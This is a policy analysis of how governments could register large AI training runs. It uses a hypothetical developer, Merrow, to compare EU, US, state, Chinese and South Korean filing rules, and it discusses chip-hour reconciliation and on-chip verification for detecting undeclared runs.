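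3. The company would reply within 30 days and answer any follow-up questions within a week.
4. For the next seven quarters, it would report any further activity or confirm that there was none, as some states do under the chemical weapons treaty.

The amount of warning would have depended on when Merrow planned its run. If Merrow had planned in December to start on 1 March, the bureau would have heard by mid-January, about six weeks ahead. If Merrow had made the plan in January and started on 1 February, its notice would not have been due until mid-April, when the run was nearly three-quarters finished. A quarterly calendar with a six-month forecast works well only when companies plan far ahead.

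The cluster rule covered clusters with fast internal connections and a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second. Merrow's 30,000 H100s would have reached about 3 × 10^19 in 16-bit arithmetic, or 6 × 10^19 in 8-bit, so the company would have reported its run but not its cluster. The proposal did not specify which arithmetic to use. A cluster would have needed about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold in 16-bit, or 51,000 in 8-bit. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed either the training-run or the cluster threshold.

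The government would not have published the reports. The Defense Production Act protects confidential business information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The proposed rule also had no procedure for sending reports to foreign governments.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never finalized its proposed rule. The proposal remains the most complete official design for registering both runs and clusters. The bureau defined the terms, set a filing schedule and estimated how many companies would file. The proposal provides no evidence about whether companies would have complied or how accurate their forecasts would have been.

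### Access before release and the White House accord

In June 2026, the US government issued an executive order on testing AI models before release. According to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), the order asks American companies to submit their models for a voluntary test of up to 30 days, so officials can check whether the models could exploit computer security weaknesses. The order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement.

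Within weeks, Anthropic released its Fable model to the public without taking part. The Department of Commerce responded on 12 June with export controls on Fable and on Mythos, a more powerful Anthropic model. The controls barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, after the department lifted the restrictions. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

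In October 2026, the legal publication Lawfare concluded in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the United States had a licensing system in practice, despite the order's wording. The description fits what happened to Anthropic, since a company that can lose its foreign customers and some of its staff for skipping a test has little choice but to take it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the testing framework.

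This arrangement is harder for Merrow to follow than a compulsory one because a developer can't look up which models the government wants to see, what a submission must contain or whether officials may pass the results to allies. It does know that the request comes shortly before release, so Merrow could finish its 100-day run, and perhaps use the model internally for months, before the 30 days began.

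On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control in the two-page text: a company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all three.

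All reports under the accord go to the company's own board. The accord requires no government filings and creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. If they did, the monitoring of models during training would already have produced records that a registry could use, but in 2026 the accord gave no official a right to see them.

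### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal law, so the most specific American duties come from three states. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers anyone who has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The total also includes compute the developer intends to use, so the law would cover Merrow from the first day of its run. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

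Even so, Merrow would not have to tell California that the run had begun. Its main duties would be as follows:

- **Safety framework.** Merrow publishes its procedures for managing catastrophic risks, reviews them every year and publishes any important change within 30 days.
- **Internal use.** It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This is due every three months unless Merrow sets another reasonable schedule.
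- **Release.** It publishes a report on each new frontier model when it deploys the model or earlier. The report covers intended uses, restrictions and the results of risk assessments.
- **Incidents.** It reports a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

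The internal-use summary is unusual because it gives a government some information about models before release. But Merrow could describe the risks of its internal models in general terms without giving the compute, dates or location of any training run. SB 53 lets the state share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. It does not list foreign governments, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests.

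Kaplan's figures reveal another weakness. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models each used less than 10^26 FLOP in total, they are not frontier models under SB 53, and Anthropic could release them without the report the law requires for larger ones. Anthropic would still have company-wide duties if it had trained even one model above the threshold. The EU's lower threshold is much more likely to cover these models.

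New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it close to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Large developers must also file a statement identifying the company and its owners with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and renew it every two years. These statements are the nearest American equivalent to a registry of AI companies, although they would contain nothing about individual training runs.

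Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar, except that Illinois requires audits. A large developer must have an independent third party check its compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duty to file a disclosure with the state begins in January 2027, and the safety-framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor with access to Merrow's internal records might notice an unreported incident, which a state office that only reads filings could not.

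Congress or the courts could still block the state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress. In July 2026 Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) still described the three laws as essentially a national framework, and there was no sign by early December that Congress had overridden them. A foreign government that wanted to rely on these filings would have to consider that Congress might end them at any time, and that the states have no power to make treaties.

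### China's filing system

China has been registering AI for longer than any other country. Under rules from 2022, a company whose algorithm can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of starting the service. The company reports the algorithm's type and use and submits a self-assessment. The authority publishes a list of each algorithm's name, company and filing number.

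In August 2023, China's rules on generative AI added a security assessment. In practice, a developer submits its model to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration before offering a chatbot or similar service to the public, and the national office makes the final decision. The submission covers training data, methods of blocking forbidden content and the model's answers to a bank of test questions. A company that builds an app on a model that another developer has already filed completes a simpler local registration. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the full procedure.

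The generative AI procedure, which officials call filing, works more like a licence, since a company that fails cannot offer its service. Local governments have set up services to help companies through it. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Launches First Algorithm Registration Center, Strengthening AI and Data Regulation* (2024) describes a centre in Beijing run by a company that Huawei co-founded with local government bodies. The centre offers guidance on filing large models, computing power, and help with intellectual property.

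If Merrow were a Chinese company, using 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP in a training run would not by itself require it to file. The 2023 rules exclude companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a model that Merrow used internally or sold only abroad would not be covered. A chatbot offered to the Chinese public would need a filing however little compute went into it. The published lists therefore show which companies offer AI services in China but are almost useless for estimating how much training takes place there. The rules do not provide for sharing the confidential files with other governments.

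Chinese officials and scholars discussed stricter treatment for the strongest models during 2026. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal that the law professor Chen Bing presented at a meeting of the Supreme People's Court in May. Basic open models would need only a filing, while frontier models would need a security assessment and would be subject to export controls. Developers could not normally publish the parameters of models that bear on national security. China's Commerce Ministry has also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss export controls. FDD reports that these might include simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones.

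None of this had become law when Cheung and Wang wrote in August. They explain that Beijing might hesitate because open models help China compensate for its shortage of computing power, give domestic chipmakers something to design for, and let government users run AI offline on secret data. All the versions under discussion concern the release or export of a model. Officials might have to examine a frontier model before its developer published it, but developers would not have to notify them before starting a large training run.

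### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set in the Act's implementing decree. The company responsible must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up monitoring for safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A large foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative to do this for it.

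To fall under Article 32, a system must meet the compute threshold, use the most advanced techniques and be able to affect people's lives, safety or basic rights on a large scale. When the Act began to apply, the ministry said that no model in the world yet met all the conditions, which meant that no company had to report yet. Outside analysts had already estimated that xAI's Grok 4 used several times 10^26 FLOP, so either the other conditions excluded it or the ministry did not accept the estimate.

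Merrow's model would pass the compute test by 3 per cent, well within the error of most estimates. If the model also met the other conditions, Merrow would report on how it managed the model's risks, not on when and where it trained the model. The Act does not require notice before training, nor does it require the reports to be published, and Article 32 does not mention foreign governments. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. The Korean threshold is therefore a useful precedent for defining which systems matter, but little help with early warning.

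### Which duties concern training runs

The EU's notification requirement is the only duty in force in December 2026 that can require a company to identify a model while it is still being trained, and it applies only to models intended for the EU market. The abandoned American rule would have covered training runs and computing clusters directly. The state laws and South Korea's Act use training compute to decide who is covered, but the filings they require are about risks, incidents and releases. China's filings and the federal tests concern products just before or just after they reach users.

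| Measure | Who files, and with whom | Trigger and deadline | What is public | Sharing with foreign governments | Run or product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Provider, with the European Commission | 10^25 FLOP; within two weeks of reaching it or knowing it will | List of models required, with no sign of it by December 2026 | Allowed under a confidentiality agreement | Run, if the model is for the EU market |
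| US proposed rule, 2024 (never in force) | Developer or cluster owner, with the Commerce Department | Run above 10^26 operations or large cluster; quarterly, with six-month plans | Nothing | No procedure | Runs and clusters |
| US testing framework, June 2026 | Developer, with the federal government; voluntary on paper | Planned release; access up to 30 days before | Details withheld | Unknown | Product |
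| White House accord, September 2026 | No government filing; reports go to the company's board | None | No duty to publish reports | None | Internal controls on both |
| California, in force; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | Large developers, with state offices | 10^26 operations; California sets 15 days for incidents and three months for internal-use summaries | Safety frameworks and release reports | California names only state and federal bodies | Mostly product, with some internal use |
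| China's algorithm and generative AI rules | Service provider, with the Cyberspace Administration | Public service able to influence opinion; ten working days after launch for algorithms, before launch for generative AI | Names of services and companies | No specific provision | Product |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Company responsible for the system, with the Ministry of Science and ICT | 10^26 FLOP plus other conditions; no notice before training | No duty to publish reports | No provision in Article 32 | Safety of the system throughout its life |

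## Turning company filings into one international record

Suppose Merrow is based in California and plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about three times as large as its earlier one. It rents 100,000 H100-equivalents from a local company in a country outside the US and EU that has no law on reporting AI training, and it intends to sell the model both at home and in the EU. At the rate used earlier, the run would take about 87 days.

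### One run, from planning to sale

Merrow commits the chips on 8 February 2027, trains from March to May, and uses the model internally over the summer.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Who learns of it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Merrow commits the chips | No authority |
| 22 February | EU deadline for notice | European Commission, from a confidential estimate of compute |
| 1 March | Training starts | Nobody new |
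| 3 March | Run passes 10^25 FLOP | Nobody new |
| 29 March | Run passes 10^26 FLOP | Nobody new |
| 26 May | Training ends | Nobody new |
| June to August | Merrow uses the model internally | California's Office of Emergency Services, from a confidential summary of any risk assessment |
| August | Testing before release | US federal government, if Merrow volunteers |
| 1 September | Merrow sells the model in the EU and the United States | The public, from a release report; New York's new AI office, from a statement of ownership |

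The only authority notified before the run starts is in Brussels, far from both the company and the chips. Merrow would send its notice through EU SEND, the secure platform that providers must use according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The notice would give the estimated total and explain how Merrow calculated it. A company from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, but it has until its model goes on the market to do so. Merrow would therefore probably file the February notice itself, and its later documents might arrive under the representative's name. If Merrow didn't decide to sell in the EU until August, the Commission might not be notified until then.

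Merrow doesn't have to report its run to its own federal government. Under the June 2026 executive order, developers may ask whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model", according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. Merrow could therefore ask in March, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the threshold depends on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, so Merrow can work out the day its run will pass 10^26 FLOP but not how its model will score. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August 2026 without publishing it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

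California's law covers Merrow from the first day of training, but it does not require any filing that would describe the run (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The release report covers the model's uses, risks, release date, languages and types of output, along with contact details. Merrow could complete it truthfully without saying how much compute the model used or when and where it was trained.

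In the host country, the data centre's owner knows who the customer is, how many chips it rents and for how long. The government there has no power to demand this information. Even the owner may not know that the customer is training a model. Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor their customers' work, although they technically can.

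### Why the records do not match

An official who gathered all these documents would struggle to see that they describe one run, partly because the filing thresholds differ. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would appear in the EU's records but not in California's, and nobody can convert a classified cyber benchmark into FLOP.

The documents also describe different things at different times. The Commission has a forecast from February, while California receives a product description in September. If Merrow abandoned the run after 50 days, having used 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, the Commission would have a notice for a model that was never finished, and California would have no release report. The number of filings can differ too. The EU treats all versions from one large pre-training run as a single model, whereas California requires a new report for each substantially modified version. Merrow's chat, coding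 and banking models might therefore produce one EU notice and three California reports.

The filings may even name different companies. Suppose a German firm commissions the model from Merrow and sells it under its own name. The German firm is the provider under EU law, but in California the responsible company is Merrow, which trained it. Someone comparing the two records could easily think there were two models.

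Secrecy rules vary even between American states. California may pass reports of safety incidents to the federal government, but its law does not give the same permission for summaries about internal use. New York's office may share both with other government agencies, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A federal official preparing a declaration might therefore get a summary from New York but not from California.

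A missing entry also means different things under compulsory and voluntary systems. If a large model is on the EU market and the Commission has not been notified, someone has probably broken the law. Submission to the US government is voluntary, so a developer with no entry there may have chosen not to make one.

### The steps from filing to entry

To turn such filings into one reliable entry, governments would have to:

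1. give the run a number that appears in every filing about it;
2. take the same few facts from each filing;
3. decide which state declares the run;
4. merge records that describe the same run;
5. obtain legal permission to send the facts abroad;
6. correct the entry when the facts change.

**A shared number.** The international body could give each developer a prefix and let it number its own runs, as publishers do with ISBNs. Merrow could then assign a number on 8 February, before any government knew of the run, and cite it in its filings in Brussels and California. The number should belong to the pre-training run, with suffixes for later training and released versions. This follows the EU's practice and would link the three Californian reports. A gap in the sequence would give officials a reason to ask questions, although a company could hide a run by not numbering it.

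**A minimum common record.** The entry needs only a few facts, but for Merrow's run governments hold less than half of them:

| Fact | Who has it under the laws due to be in force in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Run number | Nobody |
| Developer and owners | Commission has the developer; New York gets the main owners if Merrow is privately held |
| Total FLOP, with the number format and the stages included | Commission, as a forecast |
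| Start and end dates | Merrow and the data centre |
| Country and cluster | Merrow and the data centre |
| Chip-hours | Merrow and the data centre |

The exact address could stay in the national file, since the common record needs only the country and a cluster number.

The Commission probably can't ask Merrow for the missing facts just to fill in another organisation's form. Under the code of practice that the European Commission (2025) published for general-purpose models, the AI Office may request items from a company's documentation only if they are strictly necessary for its work under the AI Act.

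A shared number would let officials find duplicates without comparing names, dates and FLOP totals. As with dual filing, they could also check two records of the same run against each other. At 40 per cent utilisation, Merrow's run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP should use about 208 million chip-hours. If the host country reported 300 million, Merrow might have run its chips less efficiently, done other work on them or understated the run. The international body should keep both figures and ask for an explanation instead of averaging them.

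The AI Act's sharing provision covers foreign regulators, so a confidentiality agreement among several of them would fit it better than a transfer to a new treaty body. A company could also consent in its filing to the release of the common record. This would be quick for willing companies, but a company that wanted to conceal something would refuse.

**Corrections.** The February figure is an estimate, so the state should replace it with the final total soon after training ends and keep the earlier version on file. Governments need a way to make companies report changes. For example, after notice and a hearing, New York's new office can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it.

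### Which state should declare the run

Governments could assign a run to the state where the company is based, where the data centre is located or where the company sells the model. For Merrow, those are the United States, the country hosting the data centre, and every market where it sells the model, including the whole EU.

Attribution by seat gives each run one responsible state, which can usually question the engineers and demand their records. It also covers models that Merrow never sells. However, the US government cannot send an inspector into a foreign data centre without the host country's agreement, and a company might move its registered office to a country with looser oversight. Using the seat of the ultimate parent company would make such a move harder.

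The host country can inspect the data centre and compare a declaration with its own list of clusters. It is also the obvious state to question if someone spots unusual activity there. But it may have few AI specialists, and it can see chip-hours much more easily than the purpose of the work. A run spread over data centres in three countries would appear as three smaller runs, each perhaps below the threshold.

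A state that controls access to a valuable market can make foreign companies file, which is why the EU is the only authority to receive notice of Merrow's run. But market access is a poor basis for deciding which state declares a run, because a model sold in 40 countries would have 40 declaring states and a model kept for internal use might have none.

The most workable rule is for the home state to declare the run and the host to confirm the chips and dates under the same number. If the home state has not joined the agreement, the host should make the declaration. A state where the model is only sold should submit its record only if neither of the others has declared the run. Merrow's case would then need an American declaration and a confirmation from the host, and the EU's notice would serve as an independent check on the FLOP figure. Neither the home state nor the host currently has a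 law that would produce its part of this record.

### Chinese developers and offshore hardware

A rule of this kind is much harder to apply when the home state, the host and the chip supplier distrust one another. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in south-east Asian data centres to get access to NVIDIA chips. Reuters' *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* adds that they lease capacity in data centres that non-Chinese companies own and operate. The practice seems to have continued. After visiting the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues reported in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that Chinese frontier training still relied largely on advanced foreign hardware reached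 through offshore partners.

Tan describes two deals for chips from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, and the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. A B200 is roughly 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so at Merrow's rate, Tencent's chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 85 days. Tan considers INF Tech's cluster far too small to train a new frontier model. But if its chips were B200s, it could reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about eight weeks, so a registry with that threshold would need to cover it.

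These arrangements are legal under American law, but none of the governments has much reason to declare them. If China did, it would be admitting how much its leading companies depend on American chips, and its filing rules cover services offered to the public, not training. A declaration would also help the politicians in Washington who want to stop the practice. The host countries could lose business, since Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's planned capacity for five to seven years.

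A host country might not know enough to make an accurate declaration anyway. Tan warns that customers can hide behind shell companies or spread a run across several clusters. Asia Times reports that some Chinese firms install their own server cabinets abroad instead of buying computing time. The building's operator then supplies little more than space, power and cooling, and may have no record of chip-hours. A host country would have to require reports from both the building's operator and whoever controls the servers.

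The United States has leverage because it supplies the chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security could, for instance, grant export licences on the condition that a foreign data centre report customers who use more than a certain amount of compute. The bureau has not historically used its licensing power to restrict remote access. Tan suggests that officials may be saving the threat of restrictions for later, and that access to American cloud services may give US intelligence agencies insight into Chinese developers' work. The US government might therefore already know about some of these runs but be unwilling to reveal how.

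American licence conditions could produce data quickly, but China would see them as surveillance by a rival. Declarations by the host would be more acceptable, particularly if the host could first report only the customer's home country and the chip-hours, and name the customer only if another state raised a specific concern. Even then, China would probably want the United States to promise not to use a declaration to cut off the chips, which Congress would find difficult to accept. When Tan wrote in May 2026, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls.

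### A common threshold, mutual recognition or an index

With one common threshold, every country would report the same class of runs, and a report of no runs would mean the same thing everywhere. Legislators can achieve some of this by copying one another. New York's and California's laws now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions. It must consider thresholds in international standards, whether a developer can tell before training that the law applies, and whether outsiders can verify this. These are also sensible tests for an international threshold.

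The Commission can adjust the EU threshold without a new Act. But if it raised the threshold to California's 10^26 FLOP, it would no longer receive notices for models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would require new legislation. Other differences would remain even with a shared threshold, as they do between the two American states, which have different deadlines for reporting incidents.

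Under **mutual recognition**, one state accepts a filing made under another state's rules. California already allows a version of this for safety incidents. Its Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with state law. The federal rule does not have to require a report to California, so the state may never receive the information. An international registry could avoid this by recognising a foreign filing only if it came with the common record. Recognition also requires both states to impose comparable duties. The EU could not recognise an American notice of Merrow's run, because American law does not require one.

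A **thin international index** would leave the full records with national authorities. Each entry could list the run number, the declaring state, a broad compute range, the filing date and the office that holds the full record. A government that wanted more detail would have to ask that office under a confidentiality agreement. States could keep their own laws, and a leak from the index would reveal little.

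There is some Chinese interest in this kind of arrangement. Graylin and colleagues describe a conference session on cooperation over advanced AI, where the clearest proposal was for countries to connect their rules instead of adopting a single rulebook. Under the proposal, shared terms, a common reporting format and mutual recognition would let countries cooperate without much trust. The precedent offered was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union settled how their ships and aircraft should behave near one another. However, the reporting format was for AI incidents, not training runs, and the Chinese participants doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

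An index is the easiest of the three to start, but it would omit any run that the national systems miss. Under existing laws, it would contain an EU entry for Merrow and nothing from the other two countries. A state could also list a run and then refuse every request for details. The best compromise is probably an index with its own reporting floor, such as 10^25 FLOP. Members could set higher or lower thresholds for their domestic safety rules, but they would have to collect the common record for every run above the floor.

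### Standards work by AI safety institutes

Someone would have to write the common format and the rules for counting FLOP. National AI safety institutes are an obvious choice because they combine technical staff with government backing. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that could work on standards:

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable work |
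|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly US allies | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The broad membership of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC | Low | High | Low | Shared technical methods |

The three groups could work in parallel. The first group could draft a format quickly, but China would have little reason to adopt one it had not helped write. ISO and IEC typically revise standards every five years, which is much too slow for a compute threshold. They could more usefully define stable terms, such as "training run".

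In practice, the institutes have concentrated on testing. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Its mission statement described the members as technical organisations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). After a later meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

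The network met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance on best practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance helps independent evaluators choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities, keep logs and make results comparable. The members plan to address AI agents next. The paper does not cover registering training runs or counting compute.

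The guidance shows that the ten members can agree on technical methods, and a rule for counting FLOP would be simpler than much of what they have already covered. The network's limited membership is a bigger obstacle. The network includes Japan and Singapore but not China or Indonesia, so if a Chinese developer trained a model in Indonesia, neither the developer's home state nor the host state would be a member.

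### What governments could declare without new laws

Some governments could begin with information they already receive or have the power to demand.

| Existing duty or power | Usable now | What would need new law or an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| EU notice | Developer and estimated FLOP, shared with a foreign regulator under a confidentiality agreement | Dates, location and chip-hours; transfer to an international body |
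| EU list of models with systemic risk | Model names, once the Commission publishes the list | Any details of the run |
| California's release reports | Public facts about the finished model | Compute, dates and location |
| New York's disclosure statement | Company and owners, probably for American agencies only | Sharing abroad; facts about runs |
| US testing framework | Whatever a developer volunteers and agrees to share | A compulsory report |
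| US export licences for chips | Reports from foreign data centres, if officials add that condition | Equivalent reports from data centres inside the United States |
| China's filings | Published names of services and companies | Notice of training |
| South Korea's safety reports | Probably nothing about individual runs | Dates, location and permission to share |

New York requires a large developer to file its statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. Merrow trains abroad, so it could wait to file until just before its September release.

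The EU could supply the most useful partial declaration, but only for models intended for its market. The US government could use its power to license chip exports to obtain many of the missing details about foreign data centres, but this would take a political decision. That power would not help with training runs in the United States, because selling chips to a company there is not an export. If Merrow moved its run from the third country to Texas, the US government would need a new law to require the same report.

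## Finding runs that were never declared

Even if every country passed reporting laws, a registry would contain only the runs that someone reported. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, notes that the EU, the United States and China all have developers report on their own systems, and warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. A state that wants to use the registry to check on a rival therefore needs a way to find unreported runs.

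### False entries and missing entries

Suppose Merrow declares its 100-day run but reports 5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.03 × 10^26. Inspectors can check that figure, because 30,000 H100s running for 100 days should produce about twice as much. If Merrow declares nothing, inspectors have no site, date or chip count to start from.

In the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe the burden of proof as uneven. A state can show that a run took place by producing the records and the model, but to show that no other run took place, it would have to rule out everywhere one could have happened. Nuclear inspectors had the same difficulty with Iran's undeclared sites.

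*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes four kinds of violation: false declarations, honest declarations of runs that break the rules, undeclared runs on clusters that inspectors know about, and undeclared runs on clusters that nobody has declared. Anyone hiding a run will choose the route where detection is least likely, so better tests of declared runs achieve little if nobody is looking for undeclared clusters.

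### Accounting for the runs that did happen

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that a developer show that it carried out no forbidden run partly by accounting for the runs it did carry out. (Chinchilla is a language model.) If inspectors know what all the chips were doing, little capacity is left for anything else. The scheme has three parts:

1. **On the chip.** Built-in software occasionally copies the part of the model that the chip holds in memory and keeps a digital fingerprint of it. In Shavit's example, each chip does this about once every ten days, at random times.
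2. **At the data centre.** The developer keeps a transcript of each run, including the training data, settings and saved copies of the model. When inspectors find a fingerprint, the developer has to produce the matching transcript. The two sides then check, without exposing trade secrets, that this training would have produced what was on the chip.
3. **In the supply chain.** Governments track chips from the factory, so that a developer can't keep some of them off the inspectors' list.

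Inspectors need to examine only a random sample of chips. If a hidden run used half of a company's chips and left a fingerprint on each, inspectors who examined four chips would have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one that the run had used. If it used one chip in a hundred, they would need to examine about 230 for a 90 per cent chance.

Shavit calculates how many inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. An owner with 100,000 H100s would need 60 inspections a year for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 770 for 10^25 and about 24,000 for 3 × 10^23. Monitoring 10 million faster chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspections rises roughly in proportion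 to the world's stock of chips, so this estimate would soon need updating.

The scheme is a design with unsolved problems. Manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. The software also can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so owners would have to exempt some chips, and inspectors would learn nothing about the work done on them.

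### A reconciliation in chip-hours

A registry could use the same logic before the special software exists, though with less certainty. Suppose Merrow has a registered cluster of 50,000 H100s. Each chip could run for 2,160 hours in a 90-day quarter.

| Item | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Total available | 108.0 |
| Declared run, 30,000 chips for 80 days of the quarter | −57.6 |
| Answering customers' questions | −21.6 |
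| Small experiments | −10.8 |
| Repairs and idle time | −5.4 |
| **Unexplained remainder** | **12.6** |

At Merrow's usual 40 per cent utilisation, the missing hours could have produced about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for an undeclared run above the EU threshold but not for another run of 10^26. Inspectors should also repeat the calculation at a higher utilisation, since they want to know the most that those hours could have produced. At 70 per cent, the figure is about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

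A remainder justifies asking questions but doesn't prove a violation. Merrow might explain that a fault had kept about 5,800 chips out of use all quarter, and support this with repair and electricity records. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the explanation was poor, inspectors could begin a focused investigation, followed by more intrusive checks or a temporary pause of the cluster.

This calculation works only if the registry covers more than large runs. If Merrow had declared just its big run, 50.4 million chip-hours would be unexplained, enough for 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The registry therefore needs totals for serving customers, experiments and idle time as well, much like the compute account that Dean and Larsen propose. With a full account, Merrow could hide a run on a registered cluster only by recording its hours as something else, and inspectors can test that false entry.

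An incomplete cluster register is a more serious problem. If Merrow also had 10,000 unregistered H100s, they would add 21.6 million chip-hours to the true remainder, bringing it to 34.2 million. That is enough for 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, but the inspectors' table would still show 12.6 million chip-hours. The inspectors would need a separate count of Merrow's chips to notice the difference, such as one from a register of chip owners.

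The gap can be much larger for a whole country. Suppose sales records show a million H100s in a country, but its cluster register lists only 900,000. The other 100,000 might be broken, in storage or in clusters too small to register. If they were all working together, they could produce 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a quarter, three times as much as Merrow's run. This gap would exist even if operators had explained every hour on the registered clusters.

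Small accounting errors can also add up to enough chip-hours to hide a run. To rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP in that country, officials would have to account for about 97 per cent of all chip-hours. For a run of 10^25 FLOP they would need 99.7 per cent, which no inspectorate is likely to achieve. Reconciliation is therefore useful mainly for the largest runs.

Harack and colleagues similarly argue that the more compute a state has accounted for, the less it can have used in secret. They add that secret chip production would make estimates of a state's total compute misleading, although a state that invests heavily in known factories has less money and expertise left for hidden ones.

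### How ready the checks are

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, also proposes that data centres show that their recorded jobs leave too few chip-hours for a forbidden run. It is hard to prove that those jobs are real. Inspectors could re-run parts of them, but only in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code. If governments were running AI development themselves, that code might be among their most closely guarded secrets.

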